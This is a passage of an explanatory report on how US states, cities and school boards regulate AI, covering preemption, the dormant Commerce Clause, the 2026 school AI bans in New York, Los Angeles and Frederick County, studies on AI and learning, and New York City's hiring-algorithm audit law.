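# State and Local Rules for AI in the United States and Their Effect on Frontier Developers

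## How US states, cities and school boards can make rules for AI

State and local governments in the United States control how people build, sell and use artificial intelligence (AI) through statutes, ordinances, school policies, contract terms and enforcement actions. These make up most of the country's binding AI rules, because Congress has debated but not passed a comprehensive national law. They cover subjects ranging from pupils' use of chatbots to the risk that an advanced model helps someone build a biological weapon. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), a study that California's governor requested, reports that state legislators introduced hundreds of AI bills in 2024 alone. Legislators introduced more in 2026 than in 2025, a policy director at the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum said in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI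 regulations* (2026).

Frontier developers are the few large companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They typically offer the same model across the whole country, while a school board may be responsible for only a few thousand pupils. A rule from such a body might change what a frontier developer does, or it might only add to the requirements that differ from place to place. Its effect depends partly on business and partly on the law about who may make a rule and who may cancel it.

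### Where the power comes from

The US Constitution lists the powers of Congress, and its Tenth Amendment leaves the rest to the states or the people. States have a general authority, called the police power, to legislate for health, safety and welfare. The Center for the Study of Federalism's *Police Power* (2006) explains that the federal government has no equivalent and regulates most subjects through its powers to tax, spend and regulate interstate commerce. A state legislature can therefore regulate chatbots without specific constitutional authorization, as long as it does nothing the Constitution forbids. The protection of free speech is a serious constraint on laws about software that produces text and images.

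Cities are in a weaker position than states because the Constitution does not mention them, and they have only the authority their state gives them. A narrow version of that authority is Dillon's Rule, which Judge John F. Dillon of Iowa set out in 1868. Under the rule, a city has only the powers that the state expressly grants, those necessarily or fairly implied by the grants, and those essential to the city's purposes, "not simply convenient, but indispensable". If there is reasonable doubt whether a city has a power, it does not have it. State legislatures of the period met for short sessions every other year, and the National League of Cities' *Cities 101 Delegation of Power* describes local officials spending much of their time lobbying for permission to act. Under a strict form of the rule, a city that wanted to license AI tutoring services would probably need the state legislature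 to pass a bill first.

Under home rule, the more generous arrangement, a state lets its cities make local laws without asking permission for each one. *Home Rule Reinforcement* (2026), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, distinguishes two parts of home rule: initiative, a city's authority to act, and immunity, the protection of its laws from the state. Missouri adopted the first constitutional home rule provision in 1875. Early provisions like it offered both initiative and immunity, but only for "municipal affairs", which judges often read narrowly. Most home rule states now follow a different model, which the American Municipal Association proposed in 1953. It lets a city legislate about as widely as the state legislature can, but allows the legislature to override any local law.

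Many cities can pass an AI ordinance quickly, but the state legislature can override it just as quickly if companies that object persuade it to. Some states now also punish local officials who keep a forbidden ordinance in place. Between 1933 and 1982, seventeen states added clauses to their constitutions that direct courts to interpret local powers broadly or otherwise protect local control. *Home Rule Reinforcement* finds that these clauses have had moderate success, but they are of little use once a legislature explicitly overrides a city.

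School boards also draw their authority from the powers the Constitution reserves to the states. These include establishing and running schools, according to FindLaw's *The Tenth Amendment*, and states leave much of the daily work to local boards. A board controls AI mostly as an owner and a customer. It owns the laptops, runs the network, signs the software contracts and sets rules of conduct for pupils and staff. It can block a chatbot on school wifi, or refuse a contract unless the vendor promises not to train models on pupils' essays. But pupils can still use the same chatbot on a phone at home, and a conduct rule for pupils places no legal duty on the chatbot's developer.

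### Preemption

Preemption occurs when a higher government's law overrides a lower government's law. Federal law can preempt state statutes and city ordinances, and state law can preempt city ordinances. Preemption is express when the higher legislature states which lower laws it displaces, and implied when courts infer it. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2019) divides implied federal preemption into two kinds. Field preemption applies where federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves no room for state rules. Conflict preemption applies where it is impossible to obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve.

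That last possibility, obstacle preemption, is the least intuitive because it can displace a state rule even where a company could easily comply with both state and federal law. In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), an injured driver sued Honda for selling a car without a driver's airbag. Federal safety rules let carmakers choose among several restraint systems and phase them in. Honda could have obeyed both the federal rules and a duty to fit airbags, but the Supreme Court held that such a duty would defeat the federal plan to give carmakers a choice and introduce the systems gradually. A future federal AI law could displace state rules in the same way.

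Federal law that overrides state or local law ordinarily has to come from Congress, or from an agency using authority Congress gave it. A president's preference for uniform rules is not enough. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws did not itself override any of them, according to *March 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Baker Botts.

### The limit on burdening interstate commerce

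The Constitution limits state laws even where Congress has not legislated. It gives Congress the power to regulate interstate commerce, and the Supreme Court has long read into that power an implied ban on state laws that unduly restrict such commerce, known as the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts usually strike down laws that openly favour in-state businesses. They apply a milder test, from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), to laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike, and uphold such a law unless its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation to its local benefits.

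The leading recent case concerns Proposition 12, which California voters approved in 2018. It bans the sale in California of whole pork from pigs that farmers confined cruelly, wherever the farm is. California imports most of its pork, so the cost fell largely on producers elsewhere. They sued, arguing for a near-automatic ban on state laws that in practice control commerce outside the state. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected that argument unanimously and upheld the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) explains how the Justices split on the rest. Five thought the producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce, and six thought courts could weigh such burdens against a law's benefits. Justice Barrett was one of the five, but she thought the burden could not be weighed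 against a moral interest in animal welfare, and her vote helped form the majority for California.

Two of the opinions are especially relevant to AI companies. Justice Gorsuch listed what an out-of-state producer could do: change its whole operation, keep a separate compliant line for California, or leave the California market. Justice Kavanaugh answered that California's share of the market left producers little choice but to comply. The Court also did not decide what happens when two states' requirements contradict each other, so that a company cannot meet both by following the stricter one.

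Whether online services can keep a separate line for each state is therefore a practical question with legal weight. In *American Libraries Association v. Pataki*, a case from the early years of the web, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material online because publishers could not tell New Yorkers from anyone else, so that obeying New York meant changing what the whole country saw. Harvard Law Review's *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, an essay from 2026, argues that this premise has expired. Companies now locate users, verify identities and switch features on and off by jurisdiction, and the Supreme Court acknowledged how far the internet had changed when it upheld a Texas age-verification law in 2025. (That was a free-speech case, so its bearing on commerce is an inference.)

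Perault and Ramaswamy (2025) take the opposing view in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, arguing that states should police harmful uses within their borders and leave the national AI market to Congress. Their paper was published by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. The AI company xAI makes a similar argument in its suit against Colorado's AI law, objecting that the law applies whenever an AI system affects a Colorado resident, wherever the interaction happens, as JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* reports. Courts still enforce the constitutional limit on states regulating commerce outside their borders. In 2025 a federal appeals court struck down Minnesota's attempt to regulate drug manufacturers' prices to wholesalers because the sales took place outside Minnesota, according to *AIN Outlines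 Constitutional Guardrails to Protect Little Tech*, a guide from the industry group American Innovators Network.

The essay's argument looks strongest for product features, because a company can show a Texan a different chatbot from the one it shows a Nevadan. It is much less obvious how a company could comply state by state with a rule about training or testing a model before release, since it trains the model once for everybody. The pork ruling suggests that effects outside the state do not invalidate such a rule on their own, but the separate production line Gorsuch described is hard to picture for a training run.

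### Five ways to reach a frontier developer

The most direct way for a state to make rules for AI is to impose a legal duty on the company itself. Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification", the generation of realistic nude images of real people, took effect on August 1, 2026, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued on free-speech grounds five days before the law took effect. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, the judge refused mainly because xAI had waited about three months after the law passed and had not shown irreparable harm. The ruling leaves the constitutional question mostly open, and xAI has appealed, but the state can fine the company in the meantime.

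A second way is to be a market too large for companies to leave. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the European Union's version the Brussels Effect: companies adopt EU rules even where those rules have no legal force, because compliance, though costly, costs less than exclusion from Europe. Mei and Broyde (2025), in *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power*, object that Bradford mistakes commercial calculation for agreement with the rules. Meta earns roughly a quarter of its revenue in Europe and has been fined over €2.5 billion for breaching EU privacy law, so its compliance reveals little about its values. The objection is fair, but the Brussels Effect doesn't depend on companies agreeing with the rules. Another of Mei and Broyde's examples limits the effect more. Meta responded in part by keeping European users' data in Europe, which is a separate line in Gorsuch's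 sense.

Spillover occurs when a company applies one jurisdiction's rule to users or operations outside it. Cars are the standard example. Federal law bars states from setting their own emission standards for new cars, except for California, which regulated exhaust before the federal government did and may continue if it obtains a federal waiver. Since 1977 other states have been free to adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly, and more than a dozen have. In 2019, while the first Trump administration was loosening the federal limits, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California on stricter limits for the cars they sold nationwide. The analogy with AI is weak in one respect, because federal law allows only two sets of car standards but nothing limits the number of state AI laws. California's privilege can also be taken away easily. In June 2025 President Trump signed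 resolutions of Congress that cancelled the waivers behind three of the state's vehicle rules.

A city or school district has no market of that size, but it can set terms for the AI it buys. A government can require by contract what it may lack the power to require by law, and courts largely exempt governments from the interstate commerce limit when they act as customers. Governments do not always have a strong bargaining position, however. *Algorithmic Governance in the United States* (Dedyaev, 2026) observes that public agencies rely heavily on private vendors to develop and run their AI systems, and that this reliance limits transparency and independent auditing. A vendor can also apply the terms only to the version it sells to that customer and leave its consumer product unchanged.

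Lawsuits and disclosure requirements expose what a company does. A state attorney general can sue under general consumer protection law without waiting for an AI statute, and some statutes include a private right of action, which lets injured people sue. Either kind of case can make internal documents public, and a settlement can require changes that no legislature voted for. States can also require companies to publish information. Bommasani and colleagues found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the AI industry and recommended disclosure requirements, protection for whistleblowers and reporting of harmful incidents after release. When a developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits severe risks, outsiders can compare the document with the company's conduct.

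Finally, a small jurisdiction can matter because others may copy its rules, which can then cover a large market. A bill awaiting the Illinois governor's signature in June 2026 borrowed from California's and New York's laws on catastrophic risk and added an independent auditor to check whether developers follow their own policies, ABC News reported. Copying can also make the rules more inconsistent across states, because legislators usually amend what they copy.

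### Telling influence from coincidence

Many rules about AI bind someone other than the developer, such as a pupil, an employer or a city department. Others name developers but exempt most of them through a definition or a size threshold, or have no effect because nobody enforces them.

A developer's conduct changes when it changes a product or a practice, such as by introducing a new default setting or testing step. A web page that describes what the company was already doing is a change in disclosure, which may have value but should not count as a change in conduct.

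Of the three responses Gorsuch lists, a rule has effects beyond its jurisdiction only when a company changes its whole operation. If the company makes a separate version for one state, the effect stays in that state. If it withdraws, residents may be left without the product, while the product stays the same for everyone else.

The hardest question to settle is whether a company would have made a change anyway, and the evidence is of uneven quality. Timing helps, but companies prepare for laws before they take effect, so an early change may still be a response to the law. Stated reasons help less, because a company being sued has reason to deny outside pressure, while one seeking regulators' favor has reason to credit them. Other pressures, such as European law, press coverage, competitors or a death that led to litigation, often arrive in the same months. A change is stronger evidence if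 it matches an unusual detail of the statute or appears only where the statute applies. A change confined to one state is about the best proof that the state's rule caused it, but it also shows that the change did not spread.

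## School district bans on student AI use in New York, Los Angeles and Frederick County

School districts were among the first public bodies in the United States to restrict generative AI, software that produces new text, images or other content on request. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The Los Angeles Unified School District, the country's second largest, banned it that December, and New York City's school system, the largest, blocked it on school devices and networks in January 2023. Mills Rodrigo (2026) recounts in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon did the same.

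The two big districts changed course within the year. By May 2023 David Banks, then chancellor of New York's schools, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential, and in August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was looking into a more permissive policy. New York even set up an AI policy office, according to Klein (2026), in *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use. Will Other Districts Follow?*

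On September 2, 2026, both districts restricted AI again, within hours of each other. This was harder than in early 2023, when a district could deal with ChatGPT by blocking a website, because generative AI was now also part of the reading programs, search engines and laptops that schools already used.

### New York City's one-year moratorium

New York's restrictions grew out of a dispute over a more permissive draft. In March 2026 the district published guidance that classified uses of AI as red (prohibited), yellow (caution) or green (approved). Red covered grading, discipline and other key decisions about students, according to Government Technology's *NYC Schools Prohibit AI for Grading, Discipline, IEPs*. Almost all student uses of AI were yellow, which left the decision to each teacher.

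In April protesters took a petition with more than 2,200 signatures to City Hall and asked for a two-year moratorium. They appealed to Mayor Zohran Mamdani rather than his schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, because the mayor controls the city's schools, Bamberger reported in *NYC parents tell Mayor Mamdani*. In June, 29 of the 51 City Council members, a majority, wrote to both men asking them to "immediately pause" generative AI in education, according to Bamberger in *Slow down AI rollout in NYC public schools*. The letter had no legal force. Fordham (2026) quoted the members' complaint that the draft had no measures on how AI's risks would affect learning, critical thinking or mental health. Samuels conceded that the draft had "missed the mark", and the district froze new purchases of educational technology for nearly two months.

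The final policy came out eight days before classes began. It applies to "student-facing" generative AI, meaning AI that students use themselves, and it also limits the time they spend alone with a screen. Samuels set out the rules by grade in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*:

| Grades | Student-facing generative AI | Individual screen time in class |
|---|---|---|
| 2-K (two-year-olds) to 2 | Banned | None |
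| 3 to 5 | Banned | Recommended limit of 30 minutes a day |
| 6 to 8 | Banned | Recommended limit of 45 minutes a day |
| 9 to 12 | Only in AI literacy lessons, supervised career courses and five pilot programs | No set limit |

The ban through 8th grade affects nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of the city's enrollment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). In every grade, the city also prohibits companion chatbots, which hold human-like conversations and can offer emotional support.

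High school students must complete two 45-minute lessons a year on how AI works, its biases and its risks. Students in career and technical courses can use AI tools that the work requires, with a teacher supervising. Up to 50,000 others can each join one pilot, in at most five classes per school. The pilots use Quill for reading and writing (15 minutes a week), Edia for math (20 minutes), Brisk Teaching for practice exercises that teachers set up (20 to 40 minutes), Playlab for building and examining small AI applications (45 minutes), and Intel AI-Ready Schools for semester-long projects (one class period a week).

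Mamdani said that none of the five programs was a chatbot and that the city was not bringing ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude into its curriculum (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference To Make Education Announcement With Chancellor Samuels*, 2026). But Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that some of the programs include chatbots that help with reading, math and grammar. Mamdani and Gould may be defining "chatbot" differently, since a tool that coaches a student through an equation can work much like a chatbot without being a general-purpose one.

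Some of the exceptions are required by law. Schools must provide any technology that a disabled student's formal education plan requires, such as software that lets a child with cerebral palsy type by moving their eyes. The city also exempts translation tools for students learning English and computer-based reading and math assessments that track progress through the year. Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons or draft messages to parents, but they can't use it for grading, monitoring behavior or decisions such as promotion and graduation.

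The coalition that had asked for two years called the policy a step in the right direction but wanted tighter rules for high schools, arguing that teenagers are especially likely to rely on chatbots for emotional support. Richard Buery, head of the antipoverty charity Robin Hood Foundation, called a blanket ban through middle school a mistake and said educators were already using AI tools to give faster feedback. Jean-Claude Brizard, head of the education nonprofit Digital Promise, told Klein that better-off children would still learn to use AI at home while poorer ones would miss out. Mamdani said the ban would last one year instead of two because the city wanted time to evaluate it and would extend or amend it depending on the results. A coalition of students, teachers, parents, officials and outside experts is due to deliver recommendations in April 2027.

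### A surprise for the Los Angeles school board

In June 2026 the Los Angeles school board voted unanimously to limit screen time and allow no screens before 2nd grade, but it did not set a rule on AI. A new board committee met on September 2 to begin discussing an AI rule. The district's chief academic officer and head of technology told the committee that all students were already barred from using generative AI on district devices until further notice. Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, reported that senior administrators had imposed the moratorium on their own authority, in the spirit of the June vote.

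Board member Kelly Gonez had thought the previous year's policy still applied. That policy let students aged 13 or over use approved AI tools after they completed digital citizenship lessons and reviewed the district's rules, a district spokesperson told K-12 Dive. Another member, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the change but was uneasy that the board had never authorized it. Parents from the group Schools Beyond Screens had come to demand a moratorium, and they rewrote their speeches on the spot to thank the district.

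The Los Angeles ban is broader than New York's because it covers high schools without a pilot program. It reaches an estimated 378,000 students but does not apply to teachers. It is also presumably easier to reverse, since administrators imposed it without a vote and could lift it the same way. The committee is due to make its recommendations by the end of the school year.

Los Angeles had earlier tried to do much more with AI than most districts. In March 2024 it launched its own chatbot, "Ed", which it promoted as a personal assistant for each student. The startup AllHere built it under a contract worth about $6 million. About three months after the launch, the company furloughed most of its staff, and the district switched the chatbot off. That November, federal prosecutors charged AllHere's founder with defrauding investors. The district's superintendent later resigned amid a federal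 probe into the contract, according to Chalkbeat's *Chicago school board candidates sign pledge to ban AI use in schools* (2026).

### Frederick County's vote against Gemini

Frederick County, Maryland, banned Gemini, a chatbot made by the frontier developer Google, shortly after giving it to students. Cecil TV's *Maryland school districts face fall deadline to set AI policies* reported that in summer 2026 the district was considering using Gemini through the Google accounts its teachers and students already had. When classes began, the district let middle and high school students use Gemini with a teacher's permission and blocked other AI platforms on school devices.

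On October 7 the Frederick County school board voted 6-1 to ban student use of AI from pre-kindergarten through 12th grade (Rajaee, 2026, *Frederick County School Board votes to ban AI use*). The board had first considered a ban only for younger students. It kept exceptions for lessons about AI and for students with disabilities.

The members raised specific concerns. According to TechSpot's *School district makes dramatic U-turn on AI* (2026), one member was frustrated that Gemini had arrived without warning to parents, and cited bullying with AI-generated images and bad mental health advice from chatbots. Others worried that teachers could not turn Gemini off on students' devices. Scott Murphy, the district's director of curriculum, said Gemini was the only tool the district had evaluated that met the state's safety and privacy standards, but Google still lost access to the classrooms.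 Letting teachers turn Gemini off might have addressed one of the complaints, but it probably would not have changed the outcome of the 6-1 vote.

### Parental permission, a campaign pledge and approved tools

The three districts are part of a wider movement. On July 16, before New York acted, Fairfax County, Virginia, barred elementary students from using generative AI, according to FFXnow's *Fairfax County School Board approves restrictions on generative AI, digital devices* (2026). Conduit Street's *Two Largest School Districts In the US Banned AI In Classrooms* (2026) lists further bans by districts in Colorado, Kansas, Minnesota, Texas and Washington. In Baltimore, which had blocked ChatGPT in 2023, parents and teachers were campaigning for a new ban by December 2026, according to Lora's *Baltimore parents, teachers join national push to ban AI in schools* (2026).

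Florida's statewide rule leaves the decision to parents. On September 17, 2026, the state's Board of Education approved a requirement that parents opt in before students at public and charter schools interact directly with AI teaching tools, according to Saunders (2026), in *Florida adopts classroom AI rules requiring parental permission*. Many parents never return a form, and the rule will keep their children from using software they would use under an opt-out rule. If only some of the class has permission, a teacher may also have to prepare two versions of a lesson, which could discourage schools from using AI at all.

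In Chicago, the nonprofit Illinois Families for Public Schools asked school board candidates to pledge a three-year ban on AI for students and educators, which is stricter than anything New York or Los Angeles adopted. The pledge also called for a chief privacy officer, limits on screen time, and a ban on collecting biometric data, such as the voice recordings that some reading software makes. By September 1, 23 of the 45 candidates had signed. Ellen Rosenfeld, who was running unopposed, shared many of the concerns but declined to sign a multi-year commitment and was unsure whether the board had the authority to impose such a policy. Debby Pope signed, though she worried that an outright ban might keep schools from teaching students how AI works.

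Both women won seats on November 3 (Kelleher, *Chicago School Board Election Results*, 2026). The overall result is weak evidence of voters' views on AI. Chalkbeat's *Chicago just voted for its first elected school board* (2026) reported that groups favoring school choice had backed a majority of the presumed winners, and that the open questions concerned budgets, school closures and alliances. The 21 members take office in January 2027 (WTTW News, *Meet the 21 Members of Chicago's First-Ever Fully Elected Board of Education*, 2026). The campaign pledge will restrict nobody unless the board votes for a policy.

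In Haverford Township, near Philadelphia, the school board instead voted 5-3 in June to buy one-year contracts for School AI ($12,999), which offers AI tutors for students, and Brisk ($22,260), which helps teachers write quizzes and give feedback. Brisk's maker also supplies one of New York's pilots. Administrators mainly argued that 97 of the district's teachers already used a free version of Brisk and that approved tools would stop people from moving from one platform to another, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Haverford parents are worried about chatbots in classrooms*. Board member Dave Schwartz, who voted no, said he would support teaching students about AI but could not vote for a plan the district had described only vaguely.

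That argument for approved tools is serious. A district that pays for software can negotiate over student data and see what students do, while a ban alone may push students toward consumer products on their phones. But a contract does not guarantee quality. School AI had acknowledged the year before that its Anne Frank character left out critical details about the Nazis' role in the Holocaust. Haverford's technology director said the district could choose not to use the historical figures.

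State legislatures have also begun to act. Utah banned schools from using AI to grade work or make high-stakes decisions about students, and seven states passed laws in 2026 on school-issued devices and digital tools, according to Klein. The federal government has mostly left the matter to states and local boards. President Trump signed an order in 2025 promoting AI in schools, but the US Department of Education acknowledged in an August 2026 letter that limits on devices are ultimately a local decision, K-12 Dive reported.

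### How a ban works on a school laptop

The simplest of a district's three main technical controls is a filter, which checks each address a student tries to open against a list of forbidden sites or categories. A filter on the school's network works only at school, while one installed on a laptop also works at home. Los Angeles relies on software that blocks generative AI tools on student laptops and tablets, according to *LAUSD students barred from AI use* (Dale, 2026).

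Account settings are the second control. When a district gives students accounts with Google or another company, its administrators can switch services on or off for everyone or for particular groups. A district can therefore offer Gemini to a 10th grader and withhold it from a 4th grader with an identical laptop. Administrators control the setting, which would explain why Frederick County's teachers couldn't change it for their own classes.

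The third control is a list of approved products. In New York, every tool must pass a data privacy and security review before students use it, and state law requires the vendor to sign an agreement on handling student information. The review does not yet cover algorithmic bias or whether students learn from the product, although the city has promised to add both. Principals can buy smaller products directly from a vendor, but under the new policy the district's technology, legal and contracts staff also check any new request below $25,000.

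These controls work well against a chatbot with its own web address but badly against AI built into other products. Google Search, which a district can hardly block, now summarizes its results with generative AI by default. Los Angeles told students not to interact with the summaries, but Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, points out that students can't easily "unsee" an answer at the top of the page. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews children's technology, rated the summaries and Google's "AI mode" unacceptable for children because they gave inaccurate answers and missed warning signs of unsafe behavior. Gemini can also appear when students search on school Chromebooks, according to Walker (2026), in *A growing movement wants AI out of schools*.

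Design programs such as Canva and PowerPoint use generative AI to suggest images and layouts, and some predictive text now uses it too. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor whom Klein interviewed, thinks a ban in practice means turning off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve math problems, which leaves many odd cases. Software can also change after a district approves it. Samuels acknowledged that New York's schools might have more AI than the city had found, because companies add features through updates.

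New York City does not have good figures on AI use in its roughly 1,600 schools, and it declined to release the results of a survey on the subject, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026). Officials did not describe a way to enforce the ban, and Mamdani said he trusted teachers, principals and superintendents to follow it. Michael Mulgrew, president of the city's teachers' union, objected that the city should deal with the software at its source instead of leaving individual educators to work out afterward whether it complies.

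Personal phones are the largest gap in the bans. New York State already bans phones during the school day, so New York City's problem is mainly homework, where its policy adds little. Officials treat undisclosed AI use like plagiarism, with consequences from a meeting with parents to suspension, but teachers told Gould that such use is hard to prove. Los Angeles has no policy on students' own devices. It can track AI use on those devices only when students are logged in to a school account, so they can avoid tracking by logging out.

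### What studies have found about learning

Both sides cite research, and the results depend heavily on how students use the AI. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the strongest findings in favor of AI use, from a randomized trial with 194 undergraduates in a Harvard physics course. Over two weeks, each student took one lesson at home with an AI tutor and one in a class built around active problem-solving, with two groups using the methods in opposite order. Based on tests before and after each lesson, students learned about twice as much with the tutor, and they typically took less time. But the instructors had designed the tutor carefully and supplied it with worked solutions, and the trial covered two lessons at a highly selective university.

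*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment, with nearly a thousand high school math students in Turkey. Some practiced with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, some with a tutoring version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers, and a control group with only their books and notes. During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the tutoring version scored 127% higher. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the control group. Those who had used the tutoring version did about as well as the control group, so the guardrails largely removed the harm, but the gains in practice did not lead to better exam results.

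The study that critics of classroom AI cite most often provides weaker evidence. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 adults as they wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, and after the first session 83% of them could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with 11% in the other groups. The sample was small and included only adults, and weaker connectivity during a task does not establish that people's ability to think has declined. The poor recall is more worrying for a teacher, since writing an essay is supposed to make the student absorb the material.

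Giving AI to teachers and tutors may be safer than giving it to students. *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang et al., 2024) reports a trial with 900 human tutors and 1,800 school students, in which some tutors were randomly given an AI assistant that suggested what to say next to the student. Students whose tutors had the assistant were 4 percentage points more likely to master a topic, and the gain was 9 points for students of lower-rated tutors. New York's policy would still allow much of this use, because it restricts students' use and lets teachers plan with AI.

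None of these trials tested a ban, and the first three involved older students than the children New York's moratorium covers. Mamdani said he had yet to see a study showing benefits in elementary and middle school, apart from research sponsored by companies that stood to profit. A lack of proven benefit is a reason for a district not to buy a product, but it isn't evidence of harm. The Chicago campaigners cite a 2026 report from the Brookings Institution, a think tank, which concluded that the current risks of generative AI in children's education overshadow its benefits (Axios, *School board candidates split on AI use limits*, 2026). In an NPR/Ipsos poll that Walker cites, 55% of teachers said students mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work, and 54% said it makes critical thinking harder to build. The poll measures teachers' beliefs, and many teachers see the finished homework but not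 how the student produced it.

New York's pilots could add to the evidence, but their design will make the results hard to interpret. High schools apply and officials choose among them, so the participating classes may have more enthusiastic teachers or better equipment than those elsewhere. The city would learn more if it assigned the tools at random among the schools that applied. The city was still developing its evaluation plan when the policy came out, and the coalition that campaigned for the moratorium has criticized the lack of metrics for judging the tools.

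### What vendors changed

New York's announcement immediately affected the companies that sell educational software to the city. The city said it would disable the AI features in about 38 products it had previously allowed, and drop any product whose AI it could not turn off. It did not publish the list of products at the time, but Ailish Brady, the mayor's education adviser, named two of the companies affected: Amira, whose AI tutor listens to children read, and HMH, which publishes the most popular of the city's required reading programs.

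The companies' replies to Chalkbeat suggest that less changed than the announcement implied. HMH said its elementary reading program had no student-facing AI; if so, the city had nothing to turn off in it. Amira, which 222 of the city's schools use, said it had asked the district what the policy would mean for its product. Turning off AI features for one customer creates a separate version of the product, like the separate production line that Justice Gorsuch described for pork producers. Amira could still sell the full product in Chicago, where the district says the tool has shown promising results.

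The same is true of Google, the frontier developer with the most at stake in these cases. Brady did not directly answer when asked whether New York would disable Gemini, which comes preloaded on many students' Chromebooks, but advocates who met with city officials said they had been told it would be shut off. Frederick County's board voted to withdraw Gemini, and Chicago's district shelved a plan to give it to high school students. Each district could act through its own accounts and settings, without Google having to change Gemini or its defaults for anyone else.

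There are two competing accounts of why Chicago made its decision, and the timing fits both. Cassie Creswell, who leads the group behind the pledge, counts it as an early win for the campaign. The district says it had considered the plan only briefly and put it on hold in May because teachers wanted more training and preparation first.

Supporters of the bans expect them to influence product design eventually. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, told Klein that restrictions can push companies to remove the most problematic features. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, hopes a moratorium will give people time to work out what a safe school product would look like. The bans could plausibly influence companies that sell mainly to schools. New York and Los Angeles together restrict AI for nearly a million students, and a vendor that must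 build an off switch for them might find it cheaper to include the switch in every copy. Samuels has told vendors that they "absolutely must communicate" any updates to the city. If this led a company to notify all its customers about new AI features, that would be spillover from New York's policy. A frontier developer has less reason to respond, because schools are a small part of its business and it can reach the same teenagers through its consumer app.

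Anthropic agreed to allow districts more contract protections for privacy and safety in Claude for Teachers, according to a notice in Education Week alongside Klein's article. The pressure came from a teachers' union that had demanded the safeguards, and the product is for teachers, whom New York and Los Angeles still allow to use AI. The agreement is therefore poor evidence that bans on student use change a frontier developer's conduct. It is better evidence that contract bargaining does, particularly by an organization that represents teachers in many districts.

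Any vendor considering a redesign for New York or Los Angeles also has to guess how long the restrictions will last. Both cities dropped their first bans within months. Another quick reversal is less likely now that parents and teachers have organized, and Mills Rodrigo expects them to resist any rollback. But New York's moratorium covers only the 2026–27 school year, and a company that waits for the April report will know much more about what the city wants to buy.

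## New York City's hiring-algorithm law and city rules for buying AI

New York City's moratorium on AI in schools covers software that the city runs itself, while an older law, Local Law 144 of 2021, covers private employers. Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish the results and notify applicants. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), it was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) went through two drafts of the detailed rules and began enforcing the law on July 5, 2023.

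Cities have also tried to influence AI through what they buy. In November 2025, New York's city council passed standards for the AI that city agencies use. More than 300 public bodies across the country now use a shared list of questions for companies that sell AI to governments.

### What Local Law 144 requires

The law covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to predict how well a candidate fits a job or to sort candidates into groups, but only if it "substantially" assists or replaces the employer's judgment. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that this test is met if the employer relies only on the tool's output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence supported. The job must also be connected with an office in the city. DCWP's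 official FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), adds that the law applies to early screening as well as the final decision. The law does not apply to software that searches a résumé bank for people to invite, because they have not yet applied.

The auditor cannot work for the employer or the tool's vendor, have a financial interest in either company, or have helped develop the tool, but DCWP does not license or approve auditors. The audit compares results for men and women, for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations such as Black women. It leaves out age, disability and pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that links this omission to industry lobbying.

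The main statistic in the audit is the impact ratio: a group's selection rate divided by the selection rate of the most-selected group. Suppose a tool screens 600 applicants from two groups (the numbers are invented):

| | Applied | Advanced | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 120 | 120 ÷ 400 = 30% | 30 ÷ 30 = 1.00 |
| Group B | 200 | 52 | 52 ÷ 200 = 26% | 26 ÷ 30 = 0.87 |

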